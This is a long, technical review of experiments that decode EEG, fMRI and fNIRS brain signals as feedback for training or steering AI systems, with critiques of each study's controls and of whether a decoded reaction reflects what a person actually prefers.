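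In *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023) scanned 22 people as they looked at photographs of 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's new menu. Activity in the ventral striatum had a correlation of 0.28 with the dishes' actual sales over a year, so it explained about 8% of the variation in sales between dishes.

Effects found in samples this small may well be weaker in larger samples. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging*, which draws on 63 analyses and almost 53,000 participants, finds that sampling error exaggerates how much effect sizes vary across the brain, but less so in larger samples.

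If the forecasting results hold up, they are better suited to training reward models than to the live, personal feedback that Zander has in mind. A reward model usually predicts what annotators in general will prefer, so a signal of shared value could help train it. A developer could have 20 or 30 people read the same answer in a scanner and average their responses. But this would produce only one number per answer, several seconds late, and would reveal little about any particular reader.

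### Errors and surprises in EEG

Scalp electrodes can't isolate activity in the ventral striatum, so EEG researchers look for responses to events whose timing they know. The most useful of these for AI feedback is probably the error-related potential. When people make a mistake, or watch a machine make one, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp typically dips and then rises within about half a second. The dip comes almost immediately after a person's own mistake, and slightly later after a machine's, because the person first has to see what the machine did. The response depends on a mismatch between what someone expected or intended and what happened, so a person who has no idea what the machine should have done is unlikely to produce one.

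Reading produces a different response, the N400, a negative shift in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that fits poorly with what came before. It is usually largest over the centre and back of the head. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* describes a 2004 experiment by Hagoort and colleagues in which Dutch readers saw three versions of a sentence, which described their country's trains as yellow (true), white (false) or sour (nonsensical). Both "white" and "sour" produced an N400 on average, even though the sentence about white trains made sense and was only false.

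The N400 depends on the reader's knowledge and expectations, so it isn't a reliable way to detect false statements by a chatbot. It might not appear when the reader finds a false claim plausible. For example, a reader who has never seen a Dutch train has no reason to find "white" surprising. A surprising truth could also produce the response.

In 2016, Zander and colleagues showed that a computer could act on reactions to unexpected events without the person's knowledge. Participants watched a cursor jump from point to point on a grid that had a target in one corner. The researchers calibrated a decoder on responses to jumps towards and away from the target. Each decoded response then made the cursor more or less likely to move in the same direction again. The cursor reached the target in fewer jumps than it would have taken moving at random, and the participants didn't realise that they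 were steering it. The researchers traced the response to the medial prefrontal cortex and found that the size of the response varied with how far a jump strayed from the desired direction.

This is the best demonstration of a passive interface for feedback, because the signal was involuntary and the computer used it immediately. The task was also favourable, because every jump had an exact time, the cursor could move in only a few directions, and the computer could try each one repeatedly. Repetition can make up for a mediocre decoder. If a decoder is right about a single jump 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over nine similar jumps is right about 90% of the time.

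Participants also knew where the target was, so they usually didn't expect the jumps they didn't want. Chatbot answers often don't follow this pattern. A reader may be surprised by a good answer because they hadn't thought of it, or may get the evasive boilerplate they expected.

### Moral and factual reactions to text

*Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, the 2025 study used earlier to show how a decoder works, is the closest anyone has come to testing these ideas on chatbot-like text. It looked for reactions to factual errors as well as moral reactions, and made a considerable effort to provoke the moral ones.

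The researchers screened students with four questionnaires about social hierarchy, race, homosexuality and women. They invited those who held more egalitarian views than average and spoke English well, although none were native speakers. Eighteen took part, but the researchers later excluded one for not following an instruction and four because their eye-tracking data were too noisy, which left 13.

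Each participant watched 16 news clips of about a minute on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. After each clip they read ten statements, which the researchers had written but presented as YouTube comments from strangers. Half of the statements fitted the participants' presumed views and half opposed them. After a clip about the treatment of women in Iran, for instance, one comment wished Iranian women more independence and another wanted those with uncovered heads imprisoned. As in the factual task, the last word determined which kind of statement it was, and participants pressed a button after each one, this time to agree or disagree. The researchers discarded about 17 of the 160 statements per person because the answer didn't match the expected one.

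They fitted decoders for three comparisons. The first distinguished morally charged last words from neutral words, such as "should" or "concept", from within the same statements. The second distinguished last words that participants agreed with from those they disagreed with. The third distinguished true from false statements in the separate factual set.

In the table, calibration accuracy comes from repeatedly fitting a decoder to four-fifths of the training data and checking it on the remaining fifth. Test accuracy comes from the held-back 20% of trials. The figures in brackets are for recordings with non-brain sources removed.

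| Comparison | Calibration accuracy | Test accuracy | People above chance in calibration, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral word | 78% (76%) | 76% (74%) | 13 (12 or 13, depending on the run) |
| Agreement or disagreement | 49% (50%) | 52% (52%) | 1 (2) |
| True or false statement | 66% (63%) | 62% (59%) | 12 (10) |

The decoders for agreement failed. They beat chance for one or two of the 13 people, which is about what guessing would produce. With a 5% false-positive rate per person, at least one of the 13 decoders would appear to succeed about half the time. The average test accuracy was 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 57%. This is consistent with a small effect but not a useful one, at least with this decoder and about 115 training examples per person.

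The decoders for factual errors worked, though not well. Their average of 62% is below the roughly 64% that one person's decoder needs on 30 statements to beat chance convincingly. But across all 13 people, the interval runs from about 56% to 68%, so the decoders were detecting something. Most of the effect remained when muscle and eye activity was excluded.

How much would such a decoder tell a developer? If true and false statements are equally common and the decoder is equally accurate on both, one output conveys

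1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is its accuracy. At 62% this is about 0.04 bits. A reliable button press about whether the statement is true conveys one full bit, so a developer would need around 24 decoded reactions to match it. This isn't necessarily fatal. Reward models can learn from noisy labels if there are enough of them and the noise is random, and a passive system might collect thousands in an afternoon. The labels do have to concern the right thing, though, and more data won't help if the decoder has learned to detect something else.

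The averaged responses were also odd, because false statements did not produce the expected N400. Instead, the voltage over the centre and back of the head rose from about 500 milliseconds onwards, a pattern that other studies have linked to words that don't make sense in context. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* suggests that people reading in a second language may not predict the last word strongly enough to produce an N400. If so, a decoder calibrated on native speakers might rely on the wrong signal for second-language readers.

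### What separated the moral words from the neutral ones

The study's best result, 76% on the test set for moral words, is the hardest to interpret because moral and neutral words differed in several ways besides their moral content.

Moral words stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. A neutral word stayed for 800 milliseconds plus 20 for each letter after the first, so "should" lasted 900 milliseconds. This obvious difference probably matters less than it seems, because both kinds of word were visible throughout the 200-to-800-millisecond window that the decoder used.

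The position of the words is a more serious problem. Every moral word came last in its statement, after a crosshair that appeared for about half a second. The neutral words came earlier and followed another word. After a few statements, participants would have learned that the word after the crosshair was the one that mattered and that they would then have to press a button. Their brains may have been responding to the upcoming decision or the end of the statement, regardless of what it was about. A response to the crosshair could also have continued into the period the decoder used.

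The words also differed in content. A word like "imprisoned" determines what a statement means and carries emotional weight, while "about" does neither. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* acknowledges both problems and describes the result as a broad response to morally charged words, not to morality alone.

The study's own recordings could help settle whether the moral decoder detects moral content or only a word's position or importance. In the factual task, as in the moral task, a crosshair preceded the last word of every statement, and that word decided the answer. If the moral decoder classified "sweet" in "The taste of sugar is sweet" as a moral word, it would be detecting position or importance. If it classified "sweet" as neutral, the moral interpretation would be much more plausible. None of the three published comparisons tests this.

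The other two comparisons avoid the problem because they compare only last words that follow a crosshair, but their accuracies were lower. The 76% is therefore not a reliable measure of how well EEG detects moral reactions. The study's fairest test of moral judgment produced accuracy at chance level.

### Salience is easier to detect than valence

At best, the moral decoder detected that a word mattered to the reader, but it could not distinguish approval from disapproval. For example, someone who cares about women's rights reacts both to "Women deserve more independence" and to a call to imprison women.

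Value and salience may be hard to separate in scalp recordings because of which brain signals reach the scalp. With fMRI, researchers can separate them by comparing rewards with punishments. A large potential loss matters about as much as a large potential gain, so the two have similar salience but opposite value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* made this comparison with 18 participants. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with value, while any effect of salience was too small to detect. Activity in the ventral striatum varied with both.

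This makes the neuroforecasting results harder to interpret. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the choices of online crowds, but the nucleus accumbens belongs to the region where value and salience are mixed. A film that grabs people's attention probably raises more money, so accumbens activity could forecast success partly because it reflects excitement. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, where the signal seems more purely evaluative, did not forecast the crowds' choices.

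One candidate EEG measure of valence is frontal asymmetry, which compares rhythms over the left and right sides of the forehead. Many studies associate it with the urge to approach something. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* uses frontal asymmetry in 28 people to predict how interested a group of 497 would be in business pitches. It cites earlier work in which the same measure predicted television audiences and song popularity on Spotify.

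The results differ on which rhythm matters. The pitch study relies on the slow alpha rhythm, but *From metric to model* describes an experiment in which only asymmetry in the much faster gamma rhythm was significantly related to how much people were willing to pay. Muscles in the face and scalp also produce activity in the gamma range, so that finding needs to be interpreted with particular care. A rhythm measured over several seconds of video is also poorly suited to judging one word or sentence.

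Error-related potentials come closer to measuring valence than the moral decoder does, since errors are normally unwelcome. But this holds only when the person has a goal and knows what counts as reaching it. Otherwise, the same kind of response may indicate little more than surprise.

EEG may still be able to detect approval. Agreement may take longer to form than the 800 milliseconds the decoder used, or begin at a different moment each time. The news clips may also have had little emotional effect. Participants' distress ratings rose from 1.66 to 2.33, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). However, the new result matches Andreessen's earlier reanalysis, so it doesn't rest on one experiment alone.

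A developer might be able to get valence from ratings instead of decoding it from EEG. Suppose an annotator reads an answer, gives it two out of five, and shows a strong EEG response to the third sentence. The rating shows that the annotator disliked the answer, and the EEG suggests where to look for the reason. The EEG would be used only to detect salience, since it can't provide valence. The developer would still draw the wrong conclusion if the third sentence was the only part the annotator liked.

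### New people, new days and new tasks

All the accuracies from the chatbot study come from decoders fitted and tested on the same person, in the same task and session. A practical system would need to work across people, tasks and sessions, or its users would have to spend much of their time calibrating it. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* says that current systems need a lengthy calibration for each task, person and type of electrode.

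There are physical reasons for this. The folds of the brain and the thickness of the skull differ from person to person, so the same activity produces a different pattern of voltages on each scalp. Recordings from one person also vary, because the cap never sits in quite the same place twice, the gel dries out, and alertness changes. The participants' three tasks took about three and a half hours in total, so the study provides no evidence on whether a decoder fitted one day would still work the next.

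Some fMRI evidence suggests that people share a common signal, but that it is weak. In the crowdfunding experiment, Genevsky and colleagues trained a whole-brain decoder on 29 participants and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each participant. It identified 58.7% of choices correctly, slightly above chance.

The 2017 and 2025 studies also differ in what they require people to have in common. Genevsky and colleagues measured how consistently participants responded to the same items, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. In the two experiments, consistency was 0.44 and 0.41 for the nucleus accumbens. It was 0.27 and 0.20 for the medial prefrontal cortex, and neither of those two figures was significant. These results don't rule out a common decoder of personal value, because two people can value different films and still express value through the same pattern of activity.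 But a decoder trained to predict the average response would miss much of what makes one person's evaluation different from another's.

Applying a decoder to a different task, such as normal reading, is also difficult. Words in the chatbot study appeared at least 800 milliseconds apart. At a normal reading speed of around four words a second, a reader would look at two or three more words during the 600 milliseconds that the decoder analysed, so the brain responses would overlap. The system would also need an eye tracker to match each response to a word. The researchers had participants use a simulated chatbot while recording their brain activity and eye movements, so that they could apply the decoders to that conversation, but left the results for a separate study. They had already lost four of their 18 participants because of noisy eye tracking.

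Developers build EEG foundation models to try to reduce the need for calibration. They train a large model on recordings from many people, usually by hiding parts of the signal and having the model fill them in. This requires no labels, so they can combine recordings made for different purposes. They then adapt the model to a particular task with a smaller number of labelled examples.

The main change with the models of 2025 and 2026 is that a decoder no longer has to learn the general structure of EEG from 120 sentences read by one student. This should help most when labels are scarce or a headset is unfamiliar. Somebody still has to label which reactions were approval and which were disapproval, and if the difference between them barely reaches the scalp, using one of these models won't strengthen the signal. A convincing test would adapt one of the models on some readers and check whether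 it could separate agreement from disagreement in others on a later day.

Donoso hopes to take a more ambitious approach and predict fMRI activity from EEG. *Neural networks and foundation models* describes an experiment on neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Researchers predicted fMRI-based scores from EEG alone, and the predictions contained information that ordinary EEG scores lacked. The same work suggests that future models could predict activity in valuation regions, though it calls this speculation.

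## Experiments that train or steer AI systems with brain signals

Researchers have used decoded brain signals to train game-playing programs, simulated robots and a small language model, and to decide when an image generator should try again. These experiments test the second premise, that developers can use traces of evaluation to train or steer an AI system. Feeding the signal to a learning algorithm is easy, but it is harder to show that the system learned something from the signal that it would not have learned anyway. Whether an experiment shows this depends on where the decoder's calibration labels came from and what the researchers compared their results with.

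### Error-related potentials as rewards in games

In 2010, Iturrate and colleagues used EEG responses to errors, called error-related potentials, as rewards for a robot. These signals are appealing because they are fast. A program learning to solve a maze may get a reward only when it reaches the exit, after hundreds of aimless moves. Researchers call this a sparse reward. A person watching the program sees each wrong turn at once, so error-related potentials could provide feedback on each move.

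Early experiments of this kind had few states and only two possible actions, according to *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020). These experiments also calibrated the decoder on much the same task the machine was supposed to learn. This is circular, because an experimenter who can label the calibration moves as right or wrong already knows the answer and could give it to the machine directly.

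Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by calibrating a decoder on one game and using it on another. Five people watched a program make a move every 1.5 seconds. In the first game, a cart had to catch a falling egg, so the best move was obvious and the researchers could label every brain response. They then applied the decoder to a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. Given a wrong move and a right move picked at random, the decoder gave the wrong one a higher error score about 81% of the time, compared with 89% for a decoder calibrated on the maze itself and 50% for guessing.

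In the simplest version, the decoder read the person's response to every move during training, which took about 2,070 readings per person. In another version, people watched 20 games before training began. The researchers fitted a model of which moves each person seemed to regard as correct, and used it to generate rewards. This version took about 506 readings and made training 2.25 times as fast as training without brain signals.

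The total reward was

r_total = r_game + 3 × exp(−n/80) × r_brain

where n is the number of games the program has played. The weight on the brain-derived reward starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and is only 0.02 after 400. The brain signal therefore guided the program's early exploration, and the game's own reward determined its final behaviour. That is a sensible design for a maze. It is less helpful for alignment, where developers have no reliable reward that could take over.

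The baseline was a program with no brain signal. The experiment did not test random rewards, which might have helped the program learn by making it explore more. The program learned fastest from the participant with the clearest error signals, which is some indirect evidence that the content of the feedback mattered. With five participants, this could be a coincidence.

Xu and colleagues compared EEG with button presses for labelling moves. They asked online workers to press one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. At 1.5 seconds per move, and after the researchers removed workers who had labelled fewer than half the moves, the workers correctly labelled 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones. At half a second per move, these figures fell to 56% and 22%. An EEG decoder averaged 70% for right moves and 73% for wrong ones in an analysis of 12 people. The decoder was more accurate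 than the workers were at half a second per move, but the two groups were different people in different conditions. Anonymous workers at home may have paid less attention than volunteers wearing electrodes in a laboratory. Most workers also said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds or longer to label every move correctly, and the program doesn't need to move through a maze faster than that. The study didn't compare EEG with the same volunteers pressing buttons at a comfortable pace, or just tracing the route to the exit.

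### A robot arm trained on old recordings

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) later applied the idea to a more complicated task. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it across a cluttered table. At each step, the arm received an extra reward of 1 − p, where p was the decoder's estimate of the probability that an observer had perceived an error. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of test runs. An arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions never succeeded in that period, while one with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54% of runs.

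However, during this arm's training, the researchers replayed EEG from an older public dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different robot.

It isn't obvious what the arm could have learned from these recordings. A person's reaction to one robot's mistake contains no information about another robot's move. A rule could judge each new move and select a matching recording, but then the arm would be learning from the rule, with noise added by the EEG. If the recordings play in order regardless of what the arm does, the feedback is unrelated to its behaviour. A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), describes recordings fed to the decoder in sequence and "temporally aligned", but doesn't explain how they were matched to the arm's actions. Training another arm on shuffled recordings would help settle the question.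 At best, the two studies simulate how much decoding error a learning algorithm can tolerate.

The follow-up does illustrate how hard it is to choose the weight of a neural reward, the quantity that Donoso calls α. It used

r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

where r_env is the ordinary reward from the environment. Without EEG, the arm succeeded in 22% of runs. For α from 0.1 to 0.5, the rates were 33%, 30%, 37%, 26% and 14%. The heaviest weight was therefore worse than no brain signal at all. Kim and colleagues suggest that it made the arm too cautious, as it also had the fewest collisions on average. The results varied enormously between runs, with standard deviations of about 32 to 45 percentage points, so the ranking of the moderate weights means little. And somebody could find the best weight only because the simulator reported whether the can had reached its goal. A developer who adds a neural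 score to a chatbot's reward has no equivalent signal to show when the weight is too high.

### Blood-oxygen signals and agent performance

A group at Tufts University uses fNIRS to look for a slower signal of how well an agent is performing. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) recorded prefrontal cortex activity in 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in Flappy Bird. When people only watched, the agent started out performing well and had roughly a 30% chance of switching to poor performance.

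The researchers labelled each action by comparing it with what ten near-optimal programs would have done. They trained decoders on windows long enough to cover the blood response, which lags by about five to seven seconds. A small neural network scored 76.7% at distinguishing optimal from suboptimal play, and 72.2% with a worst-case category added. The second score is arguably more impressive if the three categories were equally common, since guessing would then be right only a third of the time. They may not have been, and Santaniello and colleagues list imbalance in the data as a limitation.

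The labels describe the agent's performance, and the researchers didn't ask viewers to judge it. If a viewer didn't notice the lander drifting off course, the recording still counted as a response to suboptimal play. Timing may also be a problem. Once an agent started to fail, the researchers labelled every later moment of that attempt as suboptimal. Suboptimal moments therefore tended to come late, and a decoder could do well by detecting gradual changes in blood oxygen or attention. A useful control would be a decoder given only the elapsed time, which might do surprisingly well.

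Most of the models performed poorly with new people and new tasks, and this study did not use the signal to train an agent. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), which describes the same device and three tasks, adds that participants completed the watching tasks before the playing tasks. Differences between watching and playing might therefore also reflect practice or fatigue.

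In July 2026, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* went on to train an agent with recordings from 21 people. It compared several ways of feeding the signal into the learning algorithm. Methods that altered Q, the agent's estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring, worked best. They consistently outperformed training without the signal, probably because Q most directly influences which action the agent chooses.

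This is a better test than replaying EEG from an unrelated robot, because each recording corresponded to a known action in the same task. But the agent learned from stored data, so nobody could react to the new mistakes it made during training. The dataset also included labels for how close each action was to optimal, and a developer with those labels can train on them without brain signals.

### Cognitive Feedback: EEG and a language model

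In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) used EEG feedback to train a language model, and they believe they were the first to do so. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The participants read each sentence naturally while an eye tracker matched the EEG to individual words, although responses to neighbouring words would still overlap.

Harada and Oseki modified Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, to produce a single score for a whole sentence instead of predicting the next word. For each word in the sentence, they combined 840 numbers from the EEG with the model's numerical representation of the word, then fed the resulting sequence into the model.

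The sentences came with labels from an established dataset: 140 were positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and treated the positive sentence in each pair as preferred. They then fitted the decoder by minimising

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−[s(preferred) − s(rejected)]))

where s is the decoder's score and the sum runs over all pairs in the training data. This is the usual way of fitting a reward model to pairwise preferences. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 if the preferred sentence leads by one point, and rises to 1.31 if it trails by one point. The decoder improves most by correcting pairs that it has badly wrong.

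The researchers divided the sentences into ten groups, trained the decoder on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been used for testing. They also tried leaving out the EEG or replacing it with random numbers. The figures below are the percentages of test pairs in which the decoder gave the positive sentence the higher score.

| Input | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
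|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% | 77.4% |

For the first model, text alone raised accuracy about 29 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and EEG added another 3.6 points. The improvement from EEG was statistically significant for both models, and the comparison with random numbers shows that it didn't come merely from giving the decoder more inputs.

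A stricter control would give the decoder real EEG from a different sentence. Real recordings have a structure that random numbers lack, so they might disrupt a model less even if they contained nothing about the sentence being decoded. Another useful control would replace the EEG with the time readers spent on each word, because the eye movements that defined each word's recording could themselves reveal something about the sentence. The study also did not test EEG without text, so it is unclear how well the signal would work alone.

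The text-only model also seems a weak baseline, as it had only a few hundred labelled sentences to learn from. Harada and Oseki evaluated the finished system with a sentiment classifier trained on IMDb film reviews. It would have been interesting to test that classifier on the same 400 sentences. If it beat 82.9%, the EEG would be making up for a shortage of labelled text, which is easy to obtain.

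The larger problem is that the labels record whether a sentence was positive, which is what readers were asked to judge. They weren't asked whether they liked the sentence or wanted to see the film. A horror fan might want to see a film described as "relentlessly gruesome", but if the dataset labels that sentence negative, the decoder learns to treat the fan's response as negative. The method is called cognitive feedback, but it was calibrated to recognise sentiment, so its success is weak evidence that EEG can recognise preferences.

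In the last step, Harada and Oseki used direct preference optimisation on the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model, to write more positive film reviews. For comparison, they trained other copies on explicit human ratings and on the choices of the text-only decoder, which they treated as AI feedback. GPT-4o judged which model's reviews were more positive. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the others or slightly better.

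A large difference between the three copies of GPT-2 would have been surprising, because they were trained on almost the same data. Human ratings existed for only 47 of the sentences, which yielded 506 pairs, so Harada and Oseki limited all three methods to those pairs. If the decoders were as accurate on these pairs as they were overall, adding EEG would have corrected a net total of about 18 labels.

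They also learned it rather crudely. With more training pairs, the model trained on EEG-based choices increasingly praised films even when the opening words were hostile. Given the start of a sentence asking whether anyone really needs a 77-minute film to explain something, it answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the cast. The training worked as intended, but few people would want reviews like this, which is the usual difficulty with choosing a simple target.

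### A brain-guided image generator

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes an interface for people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with the motor neuron disease ALS, although all ten participants in the recordings were healthy. The participants' own judgments provided the labels. Each participant completed 130 trials. In each trial, they read a prompt for five seconds, looked at the prompt alongside a computer-generated image for three seconds, and pressed a button to indicate whether they were satisfied. They then judged the image again, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two answers differed. The team has compiled the recordings into a dataset called BLID.

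The best decoder, an EEG foundation model called LaBraM, distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied responses with 80.7% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. A support vector machine, a much simpler method, reached 77.9%, so using the foundation model added only 2.8 percentage points.

This is far better than the 52% that decoders achieved for agreement and disagreement in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, possibly because many of the images contained plain mistakes. If a prompt specifies seven ice cubes and the image shows five, a viewer can be dissatisfied just because they noticed the error, and EEG is relatively good at detecting when people notice errors. Other prompts tested more subjective qualities, such as aesthetics. The study reports only the combined accuracy for both kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show whether the decoder could detect dissatisfaction based on taste as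 well as on mistakes.

The decoder used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. By then, the participant knew they had to answer and may already have decided. The brain can begin preparing a movement more than a second in advance, so the decoder may have been detecting which button the person was about to press. The researchers offer two good arguments against this. Accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, then declined. Removing the electrodes over the movement areas also lowered accuracy less than removing those over any other region, while removing the frontal electrodes lowered it to 75.9%.

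Those arguments don't rule out eye movements, which strongly affect frontal electrodes. Someone who has spotted a defect may keep looking at it. The researchers filtered the recordings but, unlike in the chatbot study, describe no step for separating eye activity from brain activity. Reaction times could also have helped the decoder. If people took longer to reject an image than to accept it, the two seconds before the press would come later in the viewing of rejected images. The decoder might then detect how long ago the image had appeared. Counting back from a press also wouldn't work in a fully passive system, which has no press, or for a patient who can't move.

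It is also unclear whether the researchers kept test images out of the training set, because they describe no rule for doing so. If several people saw the same image, or if both judgments of an image contributed recordings, the decoder may have learned to recognise responses to particular images. For example, a picture of a seven-legged dog that almost everyone rejects would be easy to classify if the decoder had already been trained on responses to it. Testing on new images would remove this possibility, and testing on new people would show how much calibration the system needs. The researchers acknowledge that performance without calibration for each person is still limited.

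### The generate-check-refine loop

The next step was to use the decoder to control image generation:

1. An image model generates a picture from the prompt.
2. The person looks at it, and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied.
3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the picture.
4. Otherwise, a separate AI model compares the picture with the original prompt and rewrites the prompt to correct any defects.
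5. The image model tries again, up to a maximum of five refinements.

The brain signal determines only whether the system continues, so the AI model that rewrites the prompt has to infer what is wrong. The image model itself doesn't change, so this is steering rather than training.

Five people rated the first image and the final one. The table gives the results for four of the seven image models.

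| Image model | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied after the loop | Average rating out of 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 2.56, 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% | 3.31, 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% | 3.67, 4.16 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 4.13, 4.23 |

These are large improvements, but the study measured them only against the first image. It did not test a system that refined images at random, refined every image, or let the AI model determine when to stop. Any of these might have done just as well.

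A rough calculation for GPT-4o shows why the missing controls matter. If rewriting the prompt never spoiled a good image and fixed a bad one a third of the time, a system that ignored the EEG and always refined five times would satisfy people about 95% of the time. If rewriting instead had no effect, and each new image had the same 64.8% chance of being satisfactory, a decoder that was right 80.7% of the time about both good and bad images would still raise the final figure to about 88%, because it would tend to keep the good ones. Most of the reported 92.4% could therefore be explained either by repeated rewriting, which doesn't need the brain signal, or by the decoder's selection of good images.

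Scores rose steadily with each round, and the researchers argue that this shows the EEG was guiding the process. But scores would also rise steadily without EEG if the AI model was good at correcting prompts. The EEG could more plausibly help decide when to stop, which might save computing time or prevent the system from ruining a picture the person already likes. Testing this would require counting how many refinements each method used and how often each replaced a good image with a worse one.

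The ratings are also questionable. For Doubao-seedream-4-0, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points while the average rating rose by only 0.1. Perhaps many images moved from just below people's standards to just above them. People may also have been more willing to accept an image they knew was the final version, but the study doesn't report whether they knew. The supplementary material gives success rates of around 70–75% for the strongest closed models, which doesn't match their results before or after refinement.

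### From narrow tasks to current AI systems

The evidence supports the second premise reasonably well for narrow tasks. The maze experiment provides the best evidence for training, because people understood the maze before the program had learned it, and their error signals passed on some of that understanding. The image experiment is the most relevant to preferences, since participants judged the results for themselves. None of these studies decoded people's own preferences and used them to change what a model had learned.

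Harada and Oseki also used an old language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Making its film reviews more cheerful is much less ambitious than teaching a current chatbot to be honest. None of these experiments trained or steered a frontier chatbot, or an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer. A more capable model might make better use of a weak signal. It might equally need the signal less, because it could already predict most of what the signal contains from the text.

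Finding suitable recordings is harder than getting access to the models. The loop in the image experiment doesn't need access to a model's internals, so a researcher could use it with a current closed chatbot, and could train an open-weight model directly. But when Harada and Oseki did their work, no EEG dataset existed for training language models on preferences, so they used one about sentiment. BLID has since added judgments of images, but not of chatbot answers.

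A more informative experiment would have people compare pairs of answers from a current model while wearing an EEG cap. Researchers could then train four reward models: one on the ratings alone, one on the ratings and EEG, one on the ratings and EEG shuffled between answers, and one on the ratings and reading times. They would test how well each model predicted new people's choices between new answers. If the model trained on the correctly matched EEG predicted best, the EEG would have added information missing from both the ratings and the reading times.

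Long-running agents would need a different design. A wrong move in a maze and a picture appearing on a screen both happen at a known moment, so the decoder can examine the brain's response to them. An agent that spends an hour editing files may make its worst mistake while its overseer is reading something else, when the overseer's brain signals would not reflect it.

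## Whether a decoded reaction shows what a person wants

Even a decoder that never misread a reaction could mislead a developer, because people sometimes react badly to things they want. The third premise is that traces of evaluation in the brain are evidence of what a person prefers, beyond what the person says. Most of the proposals simply assume this link between reaction and preference.

### What a reaction could be evidence of

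Suppose a patient pastes a biopsy report into a chatbot and asks what it means. The chatbot correctly says that the tumour is malignant, explains the treatments and gives the survival rates. The patient winces but keeps reading, and he would refuse a vaguer answer if offered one.

There are several things a developer might mean by "what the patient wants", and none of them is the same as the wince:

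| Term | Meaning | In the patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | What happens in the brain and body in the first moments | He winces |
| Liking | How pleasant or unpleasant an experience is | He finds the answer unpleasant to read |
| Wanting | The pull towards something | He feels compelled to read on |
| Choice | What someone does when there are alternatives | He clicks on the full explanation instead of a short summary |
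| Stated preference | What someone says they prefer | He rates the answer three out of five and calls it blunt |
| Reflective preference | What someone would endorse after informed consideration | A week later, he is glad he got the whole truth |
| Moral value | What someone thinks is right, whether or not they benefit | He thinks nobody should deceive patients, even those who would rather not know |

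Liking and wanting usually go together, so the difference is easy to miss. The standard example is addiction, in which people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Like the auction studies, most research on economic choice in the brain measures wanting. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, follow the same convention and note that it leaves out liking. A wince is mainly evidence about liking, so brain scans that track how much people would pay for a snack provide little support for a device that detects winces.

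Donoso suggests that training could penalize a model's outputs when a person's brain shows signs of negative emotion. In the patient's case, this would penalize an answer that he asked for and would ask for again. With enough patients like him, the model would learn to be evasive about cancer.

Reflective preference is probably closest to what alignment needs, because a trained system will keep acting long after the reaction has passed. The wince might still be a good reason to put the survival rates further down the page, or to ask first whether the patient wants them.

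Some reactions change within an hour. *Reward-specific satiety and motivation* (Rolls et al., 2025) describes neurons in the primate orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, that respond less to the taste of a food as the animal eats its fill. The food is as nourishing as before, and the animal will probably want it again tomorrow. An annotator who reads fifty chatbot limericks in an afternoon could similarly tire of them, and a decoder might register the later ones as worse even if their quality hasn't changed.

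Quick reactions may also reflect systematically different values from the ones people reach by thinking. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest dividing human values into three layers. The oldest layer consists of reward systems that all mammals share, such as fear, rage, care and play. The second consists of human elaborations on these, such as gift-giving and loyalty to a group, and the newest consists of the products of deliberation and thousands of years of culture. The patient's fear belongs to the oldest layer, and his belief that he is owed the truth belongs to the newest. A reaction within a second of reading probably draws more on the older layers, although culture can also train quick reactions, such as a reader's immediate recoil from a slur.

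### From a signal to a mental state

A developer has to know what the patient's reaction is before asking whether it reflects his preferences. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack describes a common mistake at this step, which he calls reverse inference. Researchers see activity in a brain region, recall that earlier studies found the region active during a certain mental process, and conclude that the process must be happening again. One of his examples is a study that scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding, but the striatum might be active for other reasons.

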